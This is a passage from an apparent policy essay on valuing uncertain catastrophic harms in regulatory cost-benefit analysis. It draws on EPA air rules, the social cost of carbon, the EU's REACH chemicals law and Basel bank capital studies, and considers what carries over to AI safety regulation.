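Physicists faced the problem around 2000, when some people worried that a new particle collider might produce "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could destroy the Earth. One group calculated that the risk over ten years was below 2 in 100 million and called the experiment safe. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that with six billion people alive, this limit allowed 120 expected deaths. Kent calculated that to match radiation safety standards, the risk could be no more than about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> a year, even if future generations were given no value.

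The 120 deaths are an upper limit, and physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think the real risk was far lower. Kent was right that a small probability alone does not make a catastrophe acceptable. But few activities could be shown to meet a limit of 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>, and a government that demanded such proof for every imaginable disaster would stop much harmless research.

Ignoring small probabilities also causes trouble. Most people would give up the certainty of saving one life for a 99.999% chance of saving a million. They might then accept a slightly lower chance of saving many more, and so on. If every step is an improvement, they end up preferring a minute chance of an enormous gain. To avoid that, they have to reject one of the steps, and it is hard to say which.

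Phillips-Robins suggests treating extraordinary estimates with more suspicion. Someone who knows what regulations usually achieve should give little weight to a very uncertain calculation that a particular regulation will save billions of lives. In some statistical models, the benefit a reasonable person expects falls as the claimed benefit rises. Phillips-Robins therefore wants agencies to publish their numbers and also explain in plain terms how the rule would prevent the disaster.

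The objection can still apply to AI, because the benefit of a rule depends on how much it lowers the chance of catastrophe. Druzin and colleagues cite surveys in which many AI researchers put that chance far above one in a million, but a single rule may lower it by less than that. If the risk of disaster is 1% and a reporting form removes one part in 100,000 of it, the reduction is 1 in 10 million. The argument for a particular form can therefore be fanatical even when the danger is serious. Supporters need to explain who will read the form and what that person could do in time.

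The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticised the precautionary principle for a related reason. If it forbids any action that might cause great harm, it forbids regulation too, since slowing a technology can also lead to deaths. According to a summary by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching project, Sunstein argues that people overlook this because they dislike losses more than they enjoy equal gains. They therefore concentrate on what a new technology might destroy and neglect the benefits that controls on it would prevent.

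Sunstein nevertheless defends a narrower principle for catastrophes. He argues that governments should take the expected loss seriously even when the worst outcome is very unlikely. When they cannot assign probabilities, they may sometimes choose the option with the least bad worst case, if this does not cost too much.

Phillips-Robins rejects that last step. A regulator who always avoided the worst case would ban a heart drug that would save thousands of lives if there were a 0.001% chance that trials had missed a serious danger. For a pandemic, no policy removes the worst case, so the principle cannot rank the policies. Officials also cannot avoid probabilities by calling them unknown, because choosing to do nothing also depends on a guess about them. Sunstein's condition about cost deals with part of this criticism, but applying it requires some judgement of how likely the disaster is.

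### Which way the count errs

A rule's full net benefit is B − C − D, where B is the expected harm it prevents, C is the cost that officials count, and D is all other costs to society, including delayed products and weaker competition. A burden count includes only −C, so it understates the net benefit when B is greater than D and overstates it when D is greater than B. Even a rule whose net benefit is understated may not be worth having, because B can exceed D without exceeding C + D.

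For reporting and incident duties on a few frontier developers, D is probably small. If so, a burden count will undervalue these duties if they lower the chance of a large loss more than trivially or produce information that someone uses. Heavy tails make the error larger because they raise B without changing C. Officials who estimate B from past years will usually miss most of it.

For licensing, bans and long compulsory delays, D could be enormous, and theory does not settle in which direction the count is wrong. A larger potential disaster magnifies the effect of a bad rule as well as a good one, so it does not settle the direction either. Suppose a licence has a 60% chance of lowering the probability of disaster by 1 in 10,000 and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, perhaps by moving development to a less careful country. The expected reduction is then only 1 in 50,000. If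 the two chances were reversed, B would be negative, and a worse potential disaster would strengthen the case against the licence.

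## How environmental regulators valued uncertain harm

For decades the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put a dollar value on preventing deaths that no doctor could trace to a particular power station. In January 2026 it stopped doing this for fine particles and ozone. Reductions in these two pollutants had accounted for most of the benefits it claimed for many air rules. Officials have also put a dollar value on harm from climate change and on diseases caused by chemicals, based on less evidence.

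### From a chimney to a dollar figure

To value cleaner air, analysts first estimate how much a rule will cut pollution from factories or power plants. They then use a model of weather and chemistry to estimate how much cleaner the air will be in each area. To work out how many deaths this will prevent, they draw on studies that followed large groups of people for years and compared death rates in cleaner and dirtier cities. Finally, they multiply the deaths avoided by the value of a statistical life.

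In simplified form, the link between air and deaths is:

deaths avoided = deaths per year × rise in death rate per unit of pollution × fall in pollution

Suppose 100,000 adults die each year in a region, and a rule lowers fine particles, which are small enough to lodge deep in the lungs, by one microgram per cubic metre. If each microgram raises the death rate by 0.6%, the rule prevents about 600 deaths a year. Valuing each prevented death at $8 million gives an annual benefit of $4.8 billion. If each microgram raises the death rate by 1.6%, the benefit is $12.8 billion. The EPA relied for years on two studies of American cities with results close to these two rates, and it usually published a benefit estimate from each.

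### The mercury rule

In December 2011 the EPA completed its first national limits on mercury and other toxic pollution from power plants that burn coal or oil. Its *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Mercury and Air Toxics Standards* (2011) put the cost at $9.6 billion a year. EPA officials could price only one benefit of reducing mercury, which damages the developing brain. They estimated that children would lose 510 fewer IQ points in total if the fish their mothers ate contained less mercury, and valued the extra future earnings at $4–6 million a year. This estimate covered only freshwater fish caught for recreation. Officials had no dollar figure for the benefits of less mercury in shop-bought fish, of preventing possible damage to the heart and immune system, or of cutting emissions of arsenic, lead and nickel.

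The equipment that removes toxic pollutants also removes sulphur dioxide, a gas that turns into fine particles in the air. Officials expected this to prevent 4,200 to 11,000 deaths a year, which brought the total benefits to $37 billion to $90 billion. That total includes the mercury benefit and a small sum for carbon dioxide, but preventing deaths from fine particles accounts for more than 90% of it. Economists call these gains co-benefits, because they come from pollutants that the rule does not target.

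Officials acknowledged that the estimate depended on debatable assumptions. They treated all fine particles as equally deadly and assumed that the risk kept falling in a straight line as the air got cleaner. Many of the avoided deaths were in places where the air was already cleaner than in any city the underlying studies had covered. Excluding those deaths leaves 73% of the total in the lower estimate, which falls from $37 billion to about $27 billion. The higher estimate comes from a study of more polluted cities, so only 11% of its deaths remain and it falls from $90 billion to about $10 billion. Both reduced estimates still exceed the rule's cost, the second only barely.

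### The same figures with a different result

In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the EPA had to consider cost when it decided whether regulating power plants was "appropriate and necessary". The EPA then considered cost and kept the rule, according to *Final Determination from EPA* by the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group.

In 2020, under President Trump, the EPA reached the opposite conclusion from the same 2011 figures. Its *Compliance Cost, HAP Benefits, and Ancillary Co-Pollutant Benefits* (2020) compared the $9.6 billion cost only with the $4–6 million benefit from mercury, plus whatever the unpriced effects of toxic pollutants might be worth. The EPA listed the co-benefits separately and accepted that a full regulatory analysis should include them, but argued that this decision should depend on the pollutants Congress had targeted in that part of the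 Clean Air Act. The priced benefits were about four to nine times the cost when co-benefits were included, but the cost was around 2,000 times the priced benefits when they were left out.

The legal argument has some force because Congress dealt with fine particles elsewhere in the Act, but it does not change how many people would live longer. The EPA left the limits in place, so for the time being the new accounting had little effect on air quality.

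The cost estimate was probably much too high as well. One consultant estimated that the rule actually cost about $2 billion a year in its first years, while an industry group reported a total of more than $18 billion. The EPA pointed out that these estimates measured different things and that any of them would still far exceed $6 million. Reilly (2021) reported in *EPA air reg's price tag* that the true costs were a fraction of the forecast, which the industry had used to oppose the rule.

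Under President Biden, the EPA restored its original finding in 2023 and tightened the limits in 2024. In February 2026, under Trump again, it repealed the 2024 changes. Hart-Curran (2026), in *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards*, compares the two official accounts, which both cover 2028 to 2037:

| Effect | 2024 tightening | 2026 repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Industry's costs | $790 million extra | $670 million saved |
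| Health effects of fine particles and ozone | $260 million benefit | No dollar figure |
| Climate effects | $130 million benefit | No dollar figure |
| Mercury and other toxic metals | Weight only | Weight only |

In the EPA's 2024 analysis, the tighter limits cost $790 million and brought $390 million in priced benefits. The EPA had relied on better technology and on benefits it could not price to justify them. In 2026 it left out the health and climate effects, which made the argument for repeal look stronger. If it had included the lost $390 million, repeal would still have shown a net saving of very roughly $280 million, though the two analyses are not strictly comparable.

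The EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026) gives other reasons for the repeal. The 2024 particle limit cost more per pound of pollution removed than the agency had accepted in similar reviews, and little cancer risk remained. The agency also thought plants burning lignite, a low-grade coal, could not reliably meet the new mercury limit. Critics replied that 93% of the industry already met the particle limit.

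The repeal also ended a requirement to monitor particle emissions continuously. In 2024 the EPA had expected the monitors to help operators find and repair faulty equipment sooner, but in 2026 it called them an unnecessary expense.

The EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Repeal of Amendments* (2026) maps the expected changes in fine particles and ozone. Officials then chose not to estimate how those changes would affect health, according to Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards*. The required summary from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists only the savings under "cost-benefit analysis" (*Environmental Protection Agency*, 2026).

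The repeal took effect on 27 April 2026, so the 2012 limits apply again. JD Supra's *EPA Rolls Back Power Plant Air Toxics Updates* reports that 20 environmental and health organisations sued in March.

### The EPA's decision to stop pricing health

On 12 January 2026, in a rule on gas turbines, the EPA announced that it would stop putting a dollar value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The agency's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) said that earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision", and that the EPA would still count emissions but would not value the benefits until it was confident enough in the modelling. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reported that the change would apply to every proposal from the agency's air office.

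Officials still put a dollar value on the effects on industry, estimating that the turbine rule would cost some operators $19.4 million and save others $53–106 million over eight years. The savings depend on a guess that companies will build two to four large, efficient turbines every five years, and on a forecast of gas prices. Officials handled this uncertainty by publishing a range, but they published no dollar figure for the health effects because those were uncertain.

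The EPA's 2024 proposal for turbines came with estimated health benefits of up to $670 million, according to Reilly (2026) in *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. An estimate for the final rule would probably have been far lower, because officials expected the rule to cut nitrogen oxides by no more than 296 tons in 2032 and to increase them slightly at first. The estimated benefits might even have been negative in some years, but publishing them would have let readers see that.

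The EPA's criticism of its old method is partly right. For many rules, officials had applied the same national average benefit to every ton of pollution, although a ton released near a large city harms more people than one released in a desert. They had admitted this limitation in the 2011 mercury analysis. The agency also doubts the estimates for places that already meet the national air-quality standard. It plans to have outside experts review any new method and to examine whether to treat those places separately.

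*How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, from the environmental economics think tank Resources for the Future, answers these arguments. Its authors, who have long experience with such estimates, point out that the EPA had published ranges and confidence intervals for decades and that independent scientific panels had repeatedly supported its methods. Most experts the agency consulted saw no level below which fine particles are harmless. The national standard is a policy judgement about acceptable risk, so air that meets it can still kill people.

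Resources for the Future also defends counting co-benefits. In 1974 the United States introduced a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit to save fuel, and it also reduced road deaths. An analyst who ignored the lives saved would have underestimated the law's benefits. The same principle requires officials to count unintended harm, as the EPA did when a rule for cement plants raised their electricity use and therefore carbon emissions.

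The think tank also complains that the EPA gave uncertainty about costs only six lines. This is a little unfair, because officials discussed the uncertainty in their turbine forecasts elsewhere in the document. But they did not treat that uncertainty as a reason to stop pricing costs. If a range is misleadingly narrow, officials can widen it or show how much of the benefit comes from places with clean air, whereas removing the range leaves readers with less information.

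Leaving out a rule's benefits can change the result of an analysis. Resources for the Future examined rules that the first Trump administration was considering for repeal. For several, including one on emissions from oil and gas wells, industry's savings alone favoured repeal, but repeal would make society worse off once the analysts counted the lost benefits.

The courts may not force the EPA to change its approach. Jeff Holmstead, who ran the agency's air office under President George W. Bush, told NPR that the EPA must consider both costs and benefits but that the law does not require it to do so in any particular way, according to his law firm, Bracewell (2026).

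Some protections do not depend on the dollar figures. In June 2026 a federal appeals court kept the stricter national standard for fine particles that the EPA had set in 2024 (King, 2026, *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*). The judges were deciding whether the EPA had the power to set the standard, not how it should value health. In August, industry groups asked the Supreme Court to review the decision (Chemnick, 2026, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*). The EPA has meanwhile rolled back its climate rules for power plants, and that decision was facing a legal challenge by September (Gardenswartz, 2026, *EPA power plant emissions rollback challenged by former officials in both parties*).

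### The social cost of carbon

In 2007, a US federal appeals court ruled against fuel-economy standards for light trucks. The regulator had priced the costs of the standards but given lower carbon emissions no value, because estimates of that value varied so widely. The judges agreed that the estimates varied, but ruled that the value was certainly not zero. After this ruling, American officials began to develop a common figure for the social cost of carbon, the damage done by one extra tonne of carbon dioxide.

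To calculate the social cost of carbon, economists run a model of the climate and the economy twice, the second time with an extra tonne of emissions, and add up the difference in damage. They use a discount rate to give future damage less weight, and the result depends heavily on the rate. Damage of $1,000 in 100 years counts as $138 today at 2% a year, $52 at 3% and about $1 at 7%.

In 2010 a group of federal agencies combined results from three models that dealt with catastrophe differently. Nordhaus's DICE included an allowance based on a survey of experts. In PAGE, the chance of a sudden, large loss of output began to rise once warming passed an uncertain threshold. FUND had no separate term for catastrophe. The group chose a central value of $21 a tonne, but it also published a value of $65, which only 5% of model runs exceeded, to represent worse outcomes than expected. It published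 these figures even though Weitzman had published the dismal theorem a year earlier, and the EPA used them in its 2011 analysis of the mercury rule.

The central value has changed with almost every administration:

| Period | Dollars per tonne | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 21 | First common estimate |
| 2013 | About 37 | Newer versions of the models |
| 2017–2020 | About 1–7 | Only damage inside the US, and higher discount rates |
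| 2021 | 51 | Worldwide damage restored, and inflation |
| 2023 | 190 | Newer damage studies and a 2% discount rate |
| Since 2025 | None | Withdrawn |

The figures use different price years, but inflation explains only a small part of the differences. The drop after 2017 came almost entirely from decisions about whose losses to count and how much weight to give future losses, not from new evidence about the climate. The rise in 2023 came from both new evidence and a different discount rate. Even the $190 estimate left out many possible tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet.

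In January 2025 President Trump withdrew the estimates and disbanded the group that had produced them. That May the White House budget office told agencies to avoid pricing greenhouse gas emissions unless a law plainly required it. The EPA cited Trump's order when it left climate effects out of its 2026 analysis of the mercury repeal. In February 2026 it also dropped its formal finding that carbon dioxide endangers human health, as Courthouse News reports.

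### A chemicals law based on two assumed percentages

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, has been in force since 2007. It requires companies to register the chemicals they make or import and to supply safety data, so many of its costs come from information obligations. It also lets the EU restrict dangerous chemicals. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2003, nobody had basic safety data for most chemicals on the market. This lack of data was the reason for the law, but it also made the law's benefits hard to estimate.

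The Commission expected REACH to cost the chemicals industry €2.3 billion over 11 years. Costs to firms that use chemicals brought the total to between €2.8 billion and €5.2 billion. To estimate the health benefits, officials assumed that chemicals caused 1% of all disease in the EU and that REACH would prevent a tenth of that. They treated this as equivalent to 4,500 fewer cancer deaths a year, valued at €1 million each. With benefits starting after ten years and a 3% discount rate, the total is about €50 billion over 30 years.

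The Commission called this figure an illustration. If REACH prevented 1% of the disease caused by chemicals instead of 10%, the benefit would be €5 billion, close to the upper estimate of the cost. The Commission's 2021 assessment of the AI Act included no such illustration for safety benefits.

Later evaluations have tested the costs better than the benefits. In its 2018 review, the Commission estimated that industry had spent €2.3–2.6 billion on registration alone, even before the last deadline had passed. The original forecast of industry's costs was therefore probably too low, unlike the forecast for the American mercury rule. The Commission still had no overall measurement of the health benefits, and repeated a figure of about €100 billion over 25 to 30 years as what they could plausibly be.

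The best later evidence is about particular restrictions. In 2021 the European Chemicals Agency estimated that the restrictions proposed between 2016 and 2020 would bring health benefits of about €2.1 billion a year, at a cost of €0.5 billion. By then officials knew much more about which chemicals were dangerous and who was exposed to them, partly because REACH had required companies to supply the data. But the estimates were still mostly forecasts, and the benefits of selected restrictions cannot confirm a guess about the whole law.

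### Which of these inputs exist for AI

Regulators put a price on harm in all three fields, but they had very different evidence.

| Input | Fine particles | Carbon dioxide | Chemicals in 2003 | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Measured and modelled | Modelled worldwide | Unknown for most chemicals | Partly visible from who uses which models |
| Harm at a given exposure | Long studies of death rates | Damage models, weakest for extreme warming | An assumed share of disease | No agreed relationship |
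| Effect of the rule | Engineering estimates | Tonnes of emissions avoided | An assumed 10% reduction | No track record |
| Value of the harm | Value of a statistical life | Lost output and lives, discounted | €1 million per death | The same values could apply |

Officials assessing AI rules could use the same value for a death avoided as those assessing air rules, but they lack a measure of danger equivalent to micrograms of pollution. The AI Act uses the amount of computing in a model's training to decide which developers have extra duties, but no study shows how many more deaths to expect from a model trained with ten times as much. An engineer can say how much sulphur a filter removes, but officials cannot say how much an incident report lowers the chance of disaster.

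The gap is smaller for more common harms, because researchers could measure, for example, how often hiring software wrongly rejects qualified applicants with and without the required checks.

Extreme warming is a closer precedent for valuing AI catastrophes than air pollution is. Economists had no record of a modern economy under such warming, so they relied partly on expert opinion. The EPA also did this for fine particles. On the National Academies' recommendation, it and the White House budget office asked specialists to judge how strongly the particles affect death rates and how uncertain that effect is. According to Resources for the Future, the agency used the answers in dozens of analyses. Those specialists had decades of death records to interpret, but experts on AI catastrophe have no comparable records, so their estimates deserve a wider range and less confidence.

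## How financial regulators valued preventing a crisis

Bank supervisors have put a value on preventing a disaster that a country might see once in a generation. Their work is the closest official precedent for pricing a tail risk from AI. After the 2007–09 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, where supervisors from the major economies agree on international standards, wanted banks to have more capital. Capital is money from shareholders that a bank never has to repay. A bank with €7 of capital for every €100 of assets can lose €7 before it owes more than it owns. Supervisors usually compare capital with risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a government bond.

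More capital makes a bank less likely to fail, but shareholders expect higher returns than lenders do, so the bank may charge its borrowers more. Economists from central banks and supervisory agencies weighed these two effects in the Basel Committee's *An assessment of the long-term economic impact of stronger capital* (2010). They used one formula, with every term a share of GDP:

net benefit per year = (fall in the yearly probability of a crisis × loss from one crisis) − output lost to dearer credit

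The first part is the expected loss avoided. A crisis can reduce output for many years, and the formula counts all of that loss in the year the crisis starts.

### Where each number came from

Two teams of researchers had listed the banking crises since 1985 in the committee's member countries. One found 34 and the other 24, because they defined a crisis differently. No country had suffered enough crises to support its own estimate, so the economists pooled the countries and divided each total by the roughly 650 country-years covered. This gave a probability of 3.6% to 5.2% a year in any one country, or about one crisis every 20 to 25 years. The result is reliable only if crises have similar causes in different countries.

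The loss from a crisis was harder to estimate. Output typically fell by 9–10% from its peak, but the total loss depended on whether output later returned to its old path. The median cumulative loss was 19% of one year's GDP in studies that assumed it would, 158% in studies that allowed for permanent damage, and 63% across all comparable studies.

The gap comes from adding up small annual losses forever. At the study's discount rate of 5%, permanently losing 1% of GDP a year is equivalent to losing 21% of GDP once. A permanent shortfall of 3% therefore costs 3 × 21 = 63% of GDP, and one of 7.5% costs 158%. At a discount rate of 2.5%, the multiplier is 41 and the 3% shortfall costs 123%.

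The Basel Committee gave the 158% figure less weight because a long slowdown may have other causes and may have helped bring on the crisis. Economies also tend to boom before a crisis, so their pre-crisis growth path looks higher than they could have sustained. But governments had spent heavily to limit the damage in most of the recorded crises, so a crisis without a rescue would probably cost more. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England estimated that the 2007–09 crisis would cost between 90% and 350% of a year's world output, depending on how much of the loss proved permanent.

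To estimate how much capital lowers the probability of a crisis, the economists averaged six models of three kinds. Some used the historical relationship between banks' capital and later crises. Others treated a country's banks like an investor's portfolio and calculated how likely several were to fail together. The third kind, from the Bank of Canada, simulated severe shocks that spread from one bank to another. The average estimate was a 4.6% chance of a crisis each year when banks had capital of 7%, the normal level before the reforms. It fell to 3.0% at 8%, 1.4% at 10% and 1.0% at 11%, so the first extra percentage point of capital lowered the probability four times as much as the fourth. The economists admitted that the rate of this decline was "very hard to pin down with confidence".

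To estimate the cost, the Basel Committee built an average bank for each of 13 countries from the accounts of 6,660 banks. It replaced some of each average bank's debt with shareholders' money, on which banks had earned almost 15% a year, and assumed that borrowers would pay the whole extra cost. Each extra percentage point of capital then raised interest rates on loans by 0.13 percentage points. In 13 models of the wider economy, this lowered output by between 0.02% and 0.35%, with a median of 0.09%. The Committee considered its estimate of the rise in interest rates close to an upper limit, because shareholders should accept a lower return from a safer bank. If they accepted 10%, interest rates would rise by 0.07 percentage points.

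### Raising capital from 7% to 10%

If banks in a country with an annual output of €1 trillion raise their capital from 7% to 10%, the yearly probability of a crisis falls by 3.2 percentage points, from 4.6% to 1.4%. If a crisis costs 63% of GDP, or €630 billion, the expected benefit is 0.032 × €630 billion = €20.2 billion a year. More expensive credit costs 0.09% of GDP for each percentage point of added capital, or €2.7 billion a year in total. The net benefit is €17.5 billion a year, close to the published result of 1.71% of GDP (€17.1 billion), which was presumably calculated from less rounded probabilities.

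The Standard Cost Model would have recorded almost none of this, because having more shareholders is not paperwork.

The next table shows how the published results change with the assumed loss. Costs and benefits are percentages of GDP per year, measured relative to capital of 7%.

| Capital ratio | Yearly chance of a crisis | Cost of dearer credit | Net benefit if a crisis costs 19% of GDP | Net benefit if it costs 63% | Net benefit if it costs 158% |
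|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 3.0% | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 2.32 |
| 10% | 1.4% | 0.27 | 0.33 | 1.71 | 4.70 |
| 12% | 0.7% | 0.45 | 0.27 | 1.94 | 5.54 |
| 13% | 0.5% | 0.54 | 0.21 | 1.96 | 5.73 |
| 15% | 0.3% | 0.72 | 0.08 | 1.92 | 5.90 |

If output recovers fully after a crisis, the best capital ratio is about 10%. If the lasting damage is moderate, the best ratio is about 13%, and if it is large, the net benefit is still rising when the ratio reaches 15%. In all three cases, banks should have more than 7%. The economists could therefore recommend a ratio above 7% much more confidently than any particular ratio, and they warned readers not to use the study to choose one.

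Whether the benefits exceed the costs also depends on the cost estimate. In the most pessimistic of the 13 models, three extra percentage points of capital would cost 1.05% of GDP a year. That is more than the benefit of about 0.6% if output recovers after a crisis, but only half the benefit in the middle case.

The Basel Committee also left some effects out of its estimate. Extra capital may make crises milder as well as rarer, but only ten crises had suitable data and the relationship was statistically weak. People also pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster, as they do when they buy insurance, and the formula leaves this out. Both omissions make the benefit look smaller. Other omitted effects could reduce the benefit, since lending might move to firms outside the rules, or banks might respond by taking risks that supervisors cannot see.

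### The same sum with other answers

Later researchers used the same structure with different inputs. David Miles, then a member of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, and two colleagues concluded in *Optimal Bank Capital* that banks should have capital of around 20% of risk-weighted assets. They expected shareholders to accept lower returns from safer banks, which reduced the estimated cost of extra capital, and they allowed for rare, very deep falls in national income.

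In 2015 other economists at the Bank of England put the best level of bank capital at only 10–14%. By then, governments were introducing rules that make a failing bank's creditors bear losses, so that the bank can be closed or rescued without public money. The economists expected these rules to make crises rarer and less costly, so extra capital would prevent less damage. One safeguard can therefore reduce the value of another, and adding up separate estimates would count some of the benefit twice.

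Simon Firestone, Amy Lorenc and Ben Ranish of the US Federal Reserve also allowed for such rules in 2017, but their range for American banks was 13–26%. They attributed its width to uncertainty about inputs such as the loss from a crisis and the effect of capital on output. Economists at the International Monetary Fund took a simpler approach and estimated how much capital would have absorbed banks' losses in past crises. They found that 15–23% would have been enough in most crises in advanced economies, as Barr (2026) reports in *Deregulating in a Financial Boom*. That figure does not show whether so much capital would have been worth its cost.

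These estimates range from 10% to 26%, which is too wide to settle most arguments between a bank and its supervisor, but none of them supports going back to 7%.

### When a court asks for the numbers

American financial regulators had a legal reason to produce such figures. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, adopted a rule that would have required companies to list director candidates nominated by large, long-term shareholders in the voting papers sent to all shareholders. Two business groups sued, and in July 2011 a federal appeals court struck the rule down in *Business Roundtable v. SEC*.

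By law, the SEC must consider how its rules affect efficiency, competition and companies' ability to raise capital. The judges ruled that it had not done so properly. The agency had expected some companies to campaign against shareholders' candidates but had not estimated what they would spend, or explained why it couldn't. The judges also thought it had relied on weak evidence that the rule would improve companies' performance and had given too little weight to studies that suggested otherwise.

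The SEC did not appeal the ruling. In March 2012 its lawyers and economists issued guidance that involved economists in drafting rules from the start. Staff had to describe what would happen without a rule, consider alternatives, quantify costs and benefits where they could, and explain why where they could not. The ruling also encouraged firms to challenge other rules that followed the financial crisis.

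The threat of a lawsuit gives an agency good reason to improve its estimates of a rule's costs before its estimates of the benefits. A company that will bear those costs can usually sue and document them for a judge. People do not know whether they would lose their jobs in a future crisis, so they rarely sue when an agency values their protection at zero.

In 2014 the same court made clear that an agency need not quantify every effect of a rule. The case concerned an SEC rule that made companies report whether their products contained minerals that finance armed groups in central Africa. The SEC had estimated the costs but said it had no data to estimate the benefits. The judges accepted this, although they struck down part of the rule on free-speech grounds.

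John Coates, a law professor at Harvard, thought that demanding full quantification was a mistake. In a 2015 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, he examined six financial rules, including the Basel capital standards, and concluded that nobody could produce precise and reliable estimates of their total costs and benefits. Bankers change their behaviour when the rules change, so patterns in past data may not hold. Regulators can seldom run experiments, and estimates of the loss from a crisis come from economic models whose results vary greatly with their assumptions. Coates called the resulting figures "guesstimates" and feared that they would make judgement look like measurement and give opponents more to attack in court. He still wanted regulators to think through costs and benefits and quantify what they could, but he did not want judges to order them to do so.

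Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl replied that regulators who refuse to estimate still have to guess. A supervisor who sets capital at 10% rather than 15% is making a judgment about how likely crises are and how much they cost, and without figures nobody can check it. They pointed out that early estimates of environmental benefits were crude too, and improved because agencies had to keep producing them. They also argued that finance is in some ways easier to assess, because most of its effects are already measured in money. They wanted agencies to agree on a standard cost for a crisis, much as they use a standard value for a statistical life.

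The guesses behind the Basel figures were good enough for a government deciding whether a 7% capital ratio was sufficient, because nearly all of them gave the same answer. But Coates is right that the choice between 12% and 14% depends mostly on what the analyst assumed about lasting damage from a crisis.

### The American revision of 2026

By 2026 the argument had moved to those higher capital ratios. The Basel Committee had finished its post-crisis standards in 2017, but the United States had still not adopted the last part. According to Banking Dive, an early US proposal would have raised the biggest banks' capital requirements by 19%, and a later version would have raised them by 9%. On 19 March 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies proposed a version that, together with changes to the Fed's stress tests, would lower the largest banks' requirements by 4.8%. According to Kress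 (2026), in *Courting Crisis*, the changes would lower the banking system's capital ratio from 13.4% to about 12.9%.

Officials and critics gave very different sums for the cut, partly because they included different changes. American Banker's *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board* reports that the Fed estimated $20–21 billion, excluding the changes to stress tests and to a separate limit on borrowing. In *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, Barr (2026) included those changes and estimated $60 billion for the eight largest banks. Kress's figure was nearly $88 billion.

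Supporters of the bank capital proposals argued mostly from the costs of regulation. In his *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*, Governor Christopher J. Waller (2026) wrote that capital requirements "are not free" and must be balanced against the harm to customers and the economy. Governor Stephen I. Miran (2026) added in his own statement that a burden on banks can affect everyone else by reducing lending. The Federal Reserve (2026) also blamed existing rules for pushing business towards less regulated lenders.

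The Financial Services Forum's *Unleash U.S. Economic Growth*, a leaflet from the biggest banks' lobby group, cites research that two extra percentage points of capital cost the American economy about $1 trillion over 30 years. Spread evenly, that is about $33 billion a year, or 0.1% of an economy of roughly $32 trillion. The Basel study estimates a higher cost for two points, 0.18% of GDP a year. On its middle assumption, raising capital from 12% to 14% would also bring a benefit of 0.19% of GDP a year, which the lobby's figure leaves out.

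Barr, the only one of the Fed's seven governors to vote against the proposals, compared the cut to buying less insurance. In his June speech, he applied the Basel study's lower loss estimates to the United States and put the cost of the 2007–09 crisis at $2.9–8.7 trillion. To estimate the benefit of keeping the old requirements from that figure, an analyst also needs to know how much the cut would raise the probability of another crisis.

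The agencies replied that 12.9% was within an "optimal range" of 10–14%, which they took from the 2010 Basel study despite its warning about choosing a level. The study's table allows a rough check, although the definition of capital has since changed. Interpolating between its rows suggests that a cut from 13.4% to 12.9% would gain the United States about $10 billion a year if crises do no lasting damage, make almost no difference if the lasting damage is moderate, and cost the country about $20 billion a year if it is large. The agencies' range is defensible, but it reflects the two milder assumptions about damage, and a regulator worried about the worst cases would choose a higher range.

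Kress objects that the agencies' analysis assumes banks would not react. In the first quarter of 2026, the largest banks spent a record $33 billion buying back their own shares, which uses up capital without financing any loans. American banks also lent more between 2009 and 2016 while they were building up capital, but this is weak evidence that capital requirements are harmless, because lending would probably have grown anyway after a deep recession. Kress wants a full quantitative assessment before any final rule. Defenders of regulation wanted regulators to do more quantitative analysis in 2026, as business had in 2011.

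One technical dispute is over how much capital banks should hold against trading risks that they cannot model properly because there are too few market prices. The Basel standards require extra capital for these risks, and the American proposal reduces that extra amount, as Barr notes. An official who leaves an uncertain benefit blank takes the opposite approach to the Basel standards, treating a lack of evidence as a reason for less protection rather than more.

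The Fed finalized the related stress-test changes on 30 September. On 1 December its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress that she expected a final vote on the capital rules by the end of the month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*).

### What carries over to AI

An official could apply the Basel formula to an AI safety rule without changing the formula's structure. The Basel study counted only lost output, so the official would have to add deaths to the loss and delayed products to the cost of the rule.

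There is no equivalent data for AI. The Basel economists had at least two dozen crises to count, while AI has not yet caused a comparable disaster. They also pooled data from 27 countries, which gave them 27 observations a year. Pooling works because a banking crisis in Sweden is evidence about the risk in Canada. If an AI disaster would affect the whole world at once, each year provides only one observation.

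Supervisors can also measure one of banking's safeguards, because every large bank reports its capital ratio and economists can compare high ratios with low ones. AI developers have no equivalent measure. The amount of computing used in training indicates how powerful a model may be, but not how well its developer controls it. Without such a measure, nobody can estimate the value of each added degree of control the way the Basel economists estimated the value of each extra percentage point of capital.

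Regulators' portfolio models calculated the chance of a rare system-wide crisis from more plentiful data on individual banks and how likely they were to fail together. Analysts could partly work around the scarcity of AI disasters in a similar way, by testing how often each safeguard around an AI model fails. Suppose a disaster requires three safeguards to fail at once, and each fails in 10% of tests. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. If one weakness defeats all three, it could be 10%. Testing each safeguard separately cannot show which is right, so analysts would also have to test them together, and the answer could change with the next model.

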